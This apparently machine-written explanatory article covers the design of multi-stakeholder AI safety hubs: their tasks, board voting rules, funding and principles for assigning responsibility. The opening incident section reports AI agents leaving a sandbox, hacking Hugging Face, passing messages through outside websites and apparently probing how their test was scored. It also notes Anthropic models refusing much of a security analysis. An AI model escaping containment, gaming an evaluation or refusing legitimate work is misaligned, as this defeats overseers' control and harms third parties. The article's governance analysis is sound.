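# Multi-stakeholder AI safety networks: dividing responsibility among users, developers, third parties and government

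## What a multi-stakeholder AI safety network is

A multi-stakeholder AI safety network connects the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence with users, outside researchers and government so that they can share what they learn about dangers. Most designs have a central organisation, or hub, through which members report problems, learn from each other's problems, agree on rules or submit to checks. A few such hubs exist. Many others are drafts, several of them written in the weeks after July 2026, when AI agents from one company broke into another's systems.

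### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from doing this and confined them to an environment without general internet access. Without being told to, agents built on the models (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) left that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) first said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. According to a later outside assessment, summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, they were mainly trying to work out how the scoring worked.

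Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face's own staff noticed and stopped it. On 16 July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and it had informed the police. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions but did not know whose model had produced them.

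OpenAI had the models and their written reasoning but did not know about the damage. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the company's first security alert to 19 July and its discovery of the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

OpenAI had also failed to share information internally. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how far this had gone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. This is a poor argument for a network between organisations, since no outside body could have passed on a warning that OpenAI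 itself had not recognised.

Hugging Face was the main victim. OpenAI found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The agents also took over code that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, was running there. JFrog, a software firm, learned from OpenAI that one of its products had previously unknown flaws. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that the agents also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to pass messages. The wiki's operator had no dealings with OpenAI that would have led either to contact the other.

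California's government learned of the hack mostly the same way the public did. The state requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing in August, an official from that office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had analyzed the law's wording in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They considered each of these conditions open to argument and the last one the hardest to meet. OpenAI did speak to law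 enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation, and in September a US Senate subcommittee demanded documents.

Outside researchers could examine the incident because OpenAI let them in. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at the company and took no payment. Much of what the public knows about its scale comes from them. They reported that more than 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI limited them to an 18-day window ending on 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated itself.

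Hugging Face needed to know where the attack came from, and its users needed to know whether their tokens were safe. The owners of the other accounts needed a warning. The incident also mattered to rival developers, because Anthropic and Meta later reported that their own agents had broken into outside systems. A government deciding whether to act needed most of this information at once, including what was known about late May, and would have had to collect it from half a dozen places.

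### The parties and the basic terms

The words for these parties vary from one law or company to the next. The table fixes how they are used here.

| Party | Meaning | In the July 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An organisation that trains an AI model or builds the core system | OpenAI |
| Vendor | An organisation that puts a developer's model into a product or service and supplies it to others | Hugging Face, which offers other organisations' models on its platform |
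| User | A person or organisation that uses an AI product without building or selling it | Hugging Face's account holders |
| Third party | An academic, evaluator, auditor or civil society group that neither builds, sells nor regulates the system | METR and Redwood Research |
| The state | Lawmakers, regulators, police and other public agencies | Cal OES, the attorney general, the Senate subcommittee |
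| Affected person | Someone whom an AI system harms or helps, whether or not they use it | The operators of the German-language wiki |

One organisation often has several of these roles. OpenAI is a developer when it trains a model and a vendor when it sells ChatGPT. Hugging Face was a vendor and a victim, and it also became a user when it tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models. They refused a large part of the work, so Hugging Face turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Laws tend to use the terms "providers" and "deployers", and their definitions do not always match the table.

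The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that was not in any product and had no customers. The people it harmed had not chosen to use it. The harm therefore did not follow the chain people usually have in mind when they think about responsibility for AI, in which the developer supplies the vendor and the vendor supplies the user. Rules that take effect only when a company releases a model would not have covered the prototype, and Arnold and Llerena argue for more visibility into unreleased models for this reason.

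Affected people are the hardest to fit into a network. They may not know that an AI system has affected them, and they have no contract or account through which to complain. Civil society groups sometimes advocate for them. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that dozens of such groups and academics asked Congress to investigate after the breach. It is unclear whether Public Citizen, one of the signers, can speak for the owner of a wiki.

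A network shares information about incidents, near misses and flaws. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety or security rule. In the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI system did both. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent probing another company's server and finding no way in. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a safety or security policy to be violated. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats "flaw" as the broadest of the terms it defines, covering cases that involve no malice or harm.

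The categories overlap. An agent that reaches the internet against its developer's rules has produced an incident under this definition even if it causes no harm, but many engineers would call the same event a near miss. The bigger practical problem is that near misses and flaws rarely become known. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be the most valuable thing companies could share, because nobody publishes an attack that failed. Krell also points to a difference from ordinary software security. When a model uses access it should never have had, there may be no patch to issue and no entry to add to a public list of vulnerabilities, so existing software channels do not quite fit.

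### How it differs from a trade association, a regulator and a network of governments

A multi-stakeholder body is an organisation in which at least two different kinds of party share in decisions. A company that sets up an advisory panel of academics but keeps the right to ignore it does not qualify, because the academics are only consulted.

A trade association's members come from one industry and make its decisions. The nearest example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. It can be useful for exchanging technical findings because its members run similar systems, but Hugging Face's users have no vote in it. A regulator, by contrast, can compel companies by law, and the state makes the final decision however widely the regulator consults. A network of governments, such as the one that links national AI safety institutes, lets states compare tests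 and methods. Companies may contribute to its work but do not make its decisions.

A multi-stakeholder body usually has less legal power than a regulator and is less unified than a trade association. But it can give the company that caused a problem, the company harmed by it and someone with no financial stake a say in what happens to information about it. This only helps if they take part, and most existing designs don't require them to.

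### What a hub adds

Organisations can share safety information without a hub. Two companies can sign an agreement about what they will tell each other, who may see it and what either may publish. But a large group needs many such agreements. If each of *n* organisations agrees terms with every other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is 66 for twelve organisations. With a hub, each organisation signs once, so twelve organisations need 12 agreements.

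Three organisations need three agreements with or without a hub, but the difference grows quickly as more join. A thirteenth member would need twelve new agreements without a hub and one with it. A network of 120 organisations would need 7,140 agreements without a hub and 120 with one.

Counting every pair somewhat overstates the hub's advantage. Not every pair has information to share, so a real group of twelve might need far fewer than 66 agreements. A single set of terms that a dozen rivals, some academics and a government agency can all sign is also much harder to write than a contract between two firms. Still, separate links are a burden, and today that burden falls on whoever finds the problem. Some flaws affect models from many developers, and those who receive a report do not pass it on by default. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who came to them with such flaws and asked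 where to report them. The answer was often several systems, each with its own form.

A hub has two other advantages. Its staff can compare reports from different companies and notice that the same control keeps failing, which no single company is in a position to do. It also gives outsiders somewhere to report problems. Pairwise agreements don't help the operator of a small website who finds strange messages on it, because that person will never be party to one.

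A hub might have helped with the gap between the two companies in July. Hugging Face could have used it to send every large developer a confidential description of the attack on 13 July and ask each to check its own systems. Instead, it published a disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection four days later, after an alert of its own. A hub might have saved a week or no time at all, depending on whether OpenAI was a member and whether anyone there checked.

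### What a hub costs

Routing everything through one organisation creates a single point of failure. If twelve companies all have separate agreements with one another and one drops out, the other eleven keep the 55 agreements among themselves. If the companies are instead linked through a hub, all twelve links fail together when the hub loses its funding or falls months behind with its reports.

The parties a hub is meant to check also have reason to capture it, which means controlling it in practice. This can happen without a bribe or a rigged vote. In the METR and Redwood investigation, OpenAI could decide which questions the investigators asked because it held the evidence, even though METR accepted no money. Neither group is a hub, but any hub that depends on its members for information is open to the same pressure. Membership can also narrow in less obvious ways. Nvidia and Hugging Face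 both helped to draft SAFE, a proposed exchange for reports of AI incidents, but they may soon have the same owner. By September, Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, according to Reuters.

A hub can also be attacked directly. If it does its job well, it accumulates records of unrepaired flaws in many companies' products, along with the names of those who reported them. Hugging Face, which Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* calls "an online hub", mostly stores models and data. The agents went there because they had inferred that it was likely to hold the material they wanted. An intruder looking for ways into AI systems would have a similar reason to target a safety hub.

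### The kinds of hub now existing or proposed

Some hubs already operate. Cal OES runs a confidential channel for reports that California law requires. Developers share information voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum. Partnership on AI brings together companies and civil society groups, and the US standards agency NIST assembled a consortium to work on measurement and guidelines. FLARE-AI, an open-source form available as an early demonstration, can send one report to several recipients.

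Others are still proposals. SAFE is a draft from an alliance of more than 120 organisations. The alliance did not include OpenAI or Anthropic when Cybersecurity Dive covered the draft's publication in August, and it joined the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, in September. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would mainly set standards and check compliance. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state lawmakers have called for an industry-wide safety pact.

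## Choosing the hub's tasks, members and funding

A hub's main possible tasks are helping members learn from incidents, routing reports of flaws to whoever can fix them, writing standards, testing models, certifying auditors and punishing breaches. Its founders have to choose among these before deciding who votes and who pays, because a body that fines companies needs different members and funding from one that forwards bug reports.

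### What each task requires

In October 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, proposed giving most of this work to an "AI Lead Rapid Response Team". Under NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023), the team would have catalogued incidents, recorded vulnerabilities, tested models and worked with companies, universities and civil society groups on consistent standards. It would have handled open, restricted and classified material. The committee's precedent was the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, set up inside an existing research centre in the 1980s. That team had basic capabilities within months. NAIAC's proposal was only advice and gave the new team no power to punish anyone.

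The six tasks differ a good deal in what they demand.

| Task | Powers | Secrecy | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from incidents | Access to a member's logs and employees after an incident | Raw accounts stay confidential; lessons go out without names | Investigators and analysts |
| Routing flaw reports | A contact at each developer and vendor who has to reply | High until someone repairs the flaw | Engineers who can sort reports every day of the week |
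| Writing standards | None to write them; a law, contract or customer has to make them count | Almost none | Measurement specialists and people who can run long meetings |
| Testing models | Guaranteed access, including to unreleased models | Very high, since some results could help an attacker | Engineers whom developers also want to hire |
| Certifying auditors | The right to grant and withdraw certificates that companies need | Moderate: reviewers read audit files but publish the list of certified firms | Experienced auditors |
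| Punishing breaches | Authority in law or contract to fine, suspend or block a release | Evidence stays confidential during a case; the penalty is public | Lawyers, investigators and a panel to hear cases |

Testing is the task a hub is most likely to lack the resources for. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the three companies are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight. SAFA would support outside groups that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA's working group was still debating whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department already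 has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members of the group think it lacks the resources to test models thoroughly.

Certifying auditors has become urgent. Six companies, including the three behind SAFA, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SAFA may not exist by then, so the companies could choose their auditors before anyone has decided what qualifications an auditor needs.

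Punishment needs the most legal authority, and industry leaders disagree about who should have it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that can, from its first day, block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight that starts with voluntary reviews (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In the United States, such a body would probably need the backing of the Securities and Exchange Commission, because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation (Fortune, 2026). SAFA's founders had not set out any enforcement powers by late September (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

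### Which tasks conflict

Members will tell the hub less if it can also punish them. Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents broke its rules by accessing the internet but did no damage. The developer loses little by describing the incident to a hub that only collects lessons. If the hub can also fine it, the developer's lawyers will want to read the report first, and they will have reason to shorten it or argue that the incident wasn't reportable. The hub can promise never to use such reports as evidence, but the member still has to believe that the people who read them won't talk to the people who set the fines.

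Testing has a milder version of this problem. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that companies might be less willing to let one institute test their models if they knew it would share the results with others. They were writing in 2024, shortly before this network of government bodies first met, and had no data on how many companies would refuse, but their prediction is plausible.

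A body that both writes and grades a test may be inclined to defend it. Suppose a hub designs a test for dangerous hacking skills and finds none in a model, which then breaks into a hospital's computers. The test may have missed the skill, or the developer may have changed the model afterwards. The hub would have to investigate which happened, and blaming the developer would protect its own reputation. An outside evaluator could more easily conclude that the test was flawed.

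If SAFA does take up testing, it will face another conflict of interest, because it would be certifying its own competitors. It could set qualifications that few rivals could meet, and auditors who depended on its certification might hesitate to dispute its test results.

Some tasks belong together, such as reading incident reports and writing standards. Staff who read the reports learn which controls keep failing, and the people who write standards need to know that. Under strict separation, they find out only if somebody remembers to send a summary. The conflict between learning and punishing is probably the hardest to manage within one organization, because even staff who behave perfectly can't stop members from fearing a fine.

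### The case for separating functions

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July 2026, makes the fullest argument for splitting the work up. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, wrote it with Elham Tabassi, who was chief AI adviser at the standards agency NIST, and Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. Nine days earlier, Hassabis had set out his own plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that developers submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of offering them in the United States. He based his plan on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokerage firms.

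Nguyen et al. considered choosing this form the easy part and listed five questions it left open. On independence, they compared developers who pay for their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. On national security, they expected a body with early access to every leading model to become a prime target for spies. Working too closely with intelligence agencies could turn it into one, but keeping too much distance might leave dangerous capabilities unexamined until an adversary found them.

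Their third question was about legitimacy. Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They also asked about access and talent. Developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, and developers also employ many of the people who know how to test these models. The last question was about measurement. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks to measure, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as a developer changes the model.

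Their main answer was to separate three functions and fund each differently. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and should be written without money from AI companies. Infrastructure is the shared testing equipment and software, which companies could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Evaluation is the testing itself, which they wanted done by institutions with a record of public-interest work. They suggested pairing the research organisation RAND, for its national security expertise, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

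They also proposed that developers commit money and model access together for several years, so that no developer could quietly withdraw either. Results would come in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Early certificates would cover a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model would soon be out of date.

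This design deals well with the problem of a body that grades its own test, but less well with influence through tools. The industry would pay for the shared equipment. Whoever builds that equipment decides what is cheap to measure, and evaluators short of money will tend to measure that. Nguyen and colleagues also don't say who would supply the neutral money for specifications. Their three functions leave out incident reports and punishment, which other bodies would have to handle.

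### Who wants a seat

Companies that buy AI have started to organise because they believe developers and governments are settling safety policy without them. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. They wrote in an open letter that corporate America had been "left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). Such companies can be both users and vendors.

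John Bailey, an adviser to the council, described two gaps to Mills. Developers must report incidents to regulators, but no rule requires them to tell the businesses that run the same models and are still managing the risk. Bailey also worried about a "kill switch", because abruptly shutting down a model after a safety problem may create a new danger for a company that has built it into a critical system. An airline or a bank is well placed to know what would break, but developers and regulators may not think to ask.

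The council is also a lobby. Its members want to make a better case for AI to a sceptical public, and they can't represent airline passengers or people with bank accounts. Vendors have their own lobby, the AI Integrators Council, which Salesforce, Docusign, Atlassian and five other firms that build AI into their products formed in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). By August 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was calling heads of banks and technology companies to recruit them for another coalition, on AI risk, according to InvestmentNews' *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026).

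Some of these companies already belonged to AI groups, but evidently did not feel that being one of many members gave them a voice in policy. NIST (2024) listed Pfizer in its AI safety consortium, and a NIST membership list also includes JPMorgan Chase. Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI* names JPMorgan for a steering committee on business use of AI, alongside civil society groups such as the Future of Privacy Forum.

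### Consultation and decision power

Delgado and colleagues (2023) documented the same gap between taking part and deciding in the design of AI systems. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, they reviewed 80 research papers that reported involving outsiders in designing an AI system, and interviewed 12 of their authors. They sorted the projects by how much power participants had, from consultation (giving opinions) through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, where participants shape the process and decide the outcome.

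The projects consulted people far more often than they gave them power to make decisions. All 80 let people influence the user interface. Only 8 involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 let them affect the model itself, for example its objective or decision threshold. No project let participants conclude that AI was the wrong solution. In 74 of the 80, the project's leaders chose who took part. Of the 68 that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

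The interviewees mostly blamed time, money and targets set by management. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and considered this better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagreed, at least where token participation replaces something more meaningful. They also found designers using stand-ins, such as policymakers they trusted to summarise what affected people thought. The people running a hub would be tempted to do the same, because it is easier to invite a professional advocate than to find the people an AI system harms.

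The 80 projects were attempts to design particular systems, so the percentages don't apply to hubs, but the distinction does. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, separates "consultative engagement", which informs other people's decisions, from "governance authority", which is binding. The essay draws on the planner Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs from manipulation to citizen control and called the middle rungs tokenism. In *Beyond the Façade*, van Geuns (2025) goes further and calls for public oversight boards with a legal right to veto uses of AI. A voluntary hub could write such a veto into its charter, but it would then have to persuade companies to join.

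### Three ways to fill the seats

The simplest method is to give each party the same number of seats. This looks fair and is easy to explain, but it also gives organizations a reason to fight over who belongs to which party, because a company that counts as a user takes a seat that might have gone to a consumer group.

Under tiered membership, all members can contribute but only some can vote. Adan and colleagues proposed a version for the network of government institutes. Core members would be countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material, and in return they would do most of the work. Associate members would be countries whose efforts were just beginning. They would join working groups and see some of the material, but not vote. Companies, universities and civil society groups would be observers, who give expert advice on particular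 projects. The plan keeps companies in the lowest tier to limit capture and the appearance of it. But it puts civil society groups there too, so a hub that copied it would lose much of what makes it multi-stakeholder.

FINRA has a public majority rule, which reserves more than half the board's seats for people from outside the industry. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board can pay less attention to the public, even though the number of public seats stays the same. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Fortune reported that Hassabis suggested independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers for the board of the body that leading developers would fund.

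SAFA's founders had not settled its membership rules as of September. According to Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the founders did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, with standards that open-source competitors had to meet but had not helped write.

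### Votes and vetoes

A group's power on the board depends on the voting rule the founders choose as well as on its number of seats. Suppose a board has 15 seats, three each for users, developers, vendors, third parties and the state, and a proposal needs two thirds of all seats, or 10 votes, to pass. If developers and vendors vote together against a proposal, only nine votes remain, so they can block any rule that would bind them.

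Any of the ten pairs of parties could veto a standard. Users and third parties, for example, could block one they considered too weak. But a veto is most useful to those who want nothing to change, and when the proposal is a new duty for industry, that will usually be industry.

With a simple majority, eight votes are enough to pass a rule. Users, third parties and the state have nine, so they can pass one over the objections of every developer and vendor, even if they lose one of their own votes. Developers and vendors can also pass their own proposals more easily, because they need two votes from elsewhere instead of the four required under the two-thirds rule.

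If the two-thirds rule stays, giving public members a majority changes less than it appears to. In the table, "industry" means developers and vendors, and "public" means everyone else.

| Board of 15 | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Can industry block alone? | Can the public seats pass a rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 public, 6 industry (three per party), two thirds | 10 | 6 | Yes | No |
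| 9 public, 6 industry (three per party), simple majority | 8 | 8 | No | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| 8 public, 7 industry, two thirds | 10 | 6 | Yes, with one vote to spare | No |
| 8 public, 7 industry, simple majority | 8 | 8 | No | Yes, if all eight agree |
| 10 public, 5 industry, two thirds | 10 | 6 | No | Yes, if all ten agree |

A charter that promises a public majority has to define who counts as public. If companies like those in America's AI Deployer Council took all three user seats, businesses would hold nine of the 15 seats, enough for a simple majority and one short of two thirds. The definition should probably exclude large corporate customers, even though they build no models.

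Empty seats also affect who can block a proposal. Suppose the three third-party members walk out, as civil society groups have done from other bodies. If the rule still counts all 15 seats, a proposal needs 10 of the remaining 12 votes, so any three members can block it and developers gain a veto on their own. If the rule counts only filled seats, a proposal needs eight votes and it takes five to block it, so developers would need two allies.

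Each rule reduces industry participation to some degree, although nobody has measured by how much. Companies should be most willing to accept equal seats with a two-thirds rule, because no decision can bind them if they jointly oppose it, but the resulting standards are likely to be weak. Under a simple majority, companies can lose any vote, and in a voluntary hub they can respond by leaving or, less visibly, by staying and telling the hub very little. They would have to concede the most under a board with ten public seats and a two-thirds rule, which probably works only where a law or an important customer requires membership.

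Offering companies control does not guarantee that they will join, either. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Li reports that public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped stall a White House plan for a public-private body. Zuckerberg objected to having a common body at all, so a veto would not have answered his objection.

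Hassabis's two stages suggest a way to reduce this drawback. A hub could start with a two-thirds rule while membership is voluntary, then switch to a public majority once membership is a condition of doing business and companies can't leave without giving up the market. The founders would have to write the switch into the charter at the start, because companies could use their veto to block it in a later vote. Some decisions should not go to a vote under any rule. For example, a warning that attackers are already using a flaw has to go out the same day, so the staff need authority to send it.

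### Who pays, and what the money buys

Membership fees are the quickest way to raise money, but they give the most influence to the members who pay the most. A hub that costs $10 million a year might charge four developers $2 million each and 20 smaller members $100,000 each. If one developer left, the hub would lose as much money as if all 20 smaller members left. The developer has no more votes than its share of seats, but the director will be aware of the potential loss when deciding whether to publish something that embarrasses it. Equal fees would remove this imbalance, but each member would have to pay about $417,000, which few civil society groups could afford.

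A levy is a charge that companies must pay by law, usually under a fixed formula. It gives them less influence over the hub than a fee does because they cannot stop paying in protest. They can still lobby over the formula, and the hub still depends on the industry as a whole. A levy's drawback is that it requires legislation. Hassabis's proposed body would initially be funded by the leading developers. Their payments would amount to a fee while participation is voluntary and come closer to a levy once it is compulsory.

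Foundation grants reduce a hub's dependence on companies, but the funder chooses the subject and the end date. The essay on the OECD site warns that a system can work well for two years and then collapse when the grant that paid for its governance runs out. Its author helps run a community-governed crisis reporting project in Malawi, where travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. A hub with equal seats has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a developer can send a salaried expert to every meeting, while a small advocacy group may have to choose between the meeting and its other work. Adan and colleagues proposed joint funding partly so that poorer members could take part in working groups, and a hub could set aside part of its fees or levy for the same purpose.

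Government funding means a hub doesn't have to rely on its members for money, but it gives officials influence over the hub's priorities, and a new government can cut it. CAISI has government backing, but people in the industry still worry that it has too little funding and expertise to examine the most complex models, ETV Bharat reports. NAIAC wanted several agencies to share the cost of its response team, with Commerce in the lead and support from departments such as Defense or Energy. This would have divided the influence among agencies and drawn on existing budgets, but the agencies might have disagreed about the team's work. A department worried about biological weapons would not want the same tests as one worried about faulty commercial software.

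The acceptable funding sources depend on the hub's task. Fees do little harm in a hub that only circulates lessons from incidents, because it makes few decisions that a large payer would want to change. They are much riskier for a hub that writes standards or punishes breaches. A hub that tests models needs access from developers as well as money. Without a right to see unreleased models, even a hub with a secure levy and excellent engineers could have nothing important to test.

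## Principles for dividing responsibility

When a hub learns of a dangerous flaw, its members may well disagree about who must fix it. The developer trained the model, a vendor put it into a product, a user relied on it and a regulator allowed the sale. Each can plausibly call one of the others responsible, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of these meanings, adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, and the customer takes the pills. The developer's training data contained the wrong figure, and the vendor had switched off a filter that would have caught it.

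| Sense | Meaning | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The party's act or omission was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm | The developer, the vendor and the customer |
| Duty | The party's role carries a task or obligation, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet | The vendor, if its job included keeping the filter on |
| Blame | The party could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the result and fell short of a reasonable standard of care | The vendor, if it knew what the filter was for |
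| Liability | The law can punish the party or make it pay | Possibly the developer, the vendor or both, depending on the country |

A customer can help to cause an overdose and hardly be to blame for it. If nobody is hurt, a vendor can neglect a duty for years without owing anyone compensation. To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. Under strict product liability, a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The law can also impose duties before any harm occurs, such as the assessments that the EU's AI Act sets out for high-risk systems.

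In this scheme, an AI system can cause an outcome and have a task, but it can't have a legal or moral duty, deserve blame or be liable. Porter and colleagues argue that this is because it cannot choose to act differently. If an AI agent breaks into a server, any blame or liability has to fall on people or organisations.

A hub that investigates incidents will spend most of its time looking for causes, but people hear "cause" as an accusation. NHS England tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word. Porter and colleagues consider this worry overstated, because causing a harm is only one of several conditions for being blameworthy or liable. Their reasoning is correct, but a company's lawyers may still object to a report that lists the company among the causes.

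### The problem of many hands

Even when everyone agrees on what "responsibility" means, so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands". The usual solutions were to blame whoever was in charge or to blame the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and preferred to judge each official by what that person had caused and chosen.

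Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applied the argument to large organisations in general and rejected several common excuses. One that AI companies often give is "If we don't release it, a rival will." If this excused one company, it would also excuse each of its rivals, and nobody would be responsible for something that several of them were ready to do. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been about to do the same thing.

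Another excuse is ignorance. Executives are still responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff were under pressure to finish quickly. By Thompson's test, the managers at OpenAI who did not know the extent of the May warning signs have an excuse only if a competent manager would not have expected warnings to get lost between teams.

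Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. It may be impossible to name one person who caused all the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but it is easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, "the Hugging Face incident" had many causes, but the decision to run a test with certain filters off probably had only a few.

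Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because the harm can be far larger than the sum of individual faults even after investigators have assigned everyone a fair share of the blame. For example, two engineers and a manager may each make a modest mistake and together cause a disaster for which none of them deserves full blame.

### Control, knowledge, benefit and ability to pay

A hub that wants to assign duties before anything goes wrong can base them on what each party controls, because it is pointless to ask people to prevent what they can't influence. A developer controls how it trains a model, and a vendor controls what its product records and who can log in. The hub also has to count control that a party chose to give up. A developer that lets anyone download its model can no longer withdraw it, and if only current control counted, the developer would also lose its duty to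 deal with flaws found later.

Assigning responsibility to whoever knows about a danger seems fair, but it has a similar weakness, because a company can then avoid responsibility by not looking. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Sometimes no single party knows enough, as in July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence.

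A third possibility is that whoever profits from an AI system should bear its risks. Profit doesn't reliably indicate who can prevent a harm, since an investor may gain a great deal and control nothing. The principle is more useful for deciding whether an activity should continue. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on liability rules, give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to the person who does it. Proper precautions cost 80 and still leave an expected damage of 30 to others. If the law requires only proper precautions, the person gains 20 and continues, although society as a whole loses 10. If the person must also pay for the damage, they would lose 10 themselves, so they stop.

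Ability to pay matters mainly after a harm. Thompson notes that an organisation usually has more capacity than its individual members to compensate victims and carry out reforms. Ability to pay is a poor rule for assigning duties, because it would make the richest company responsible for every problem, including damage from products it had nothing to do with and could not have made safer. It also affects prevention, since a small firm that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one.

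### The cheapest cost avoider

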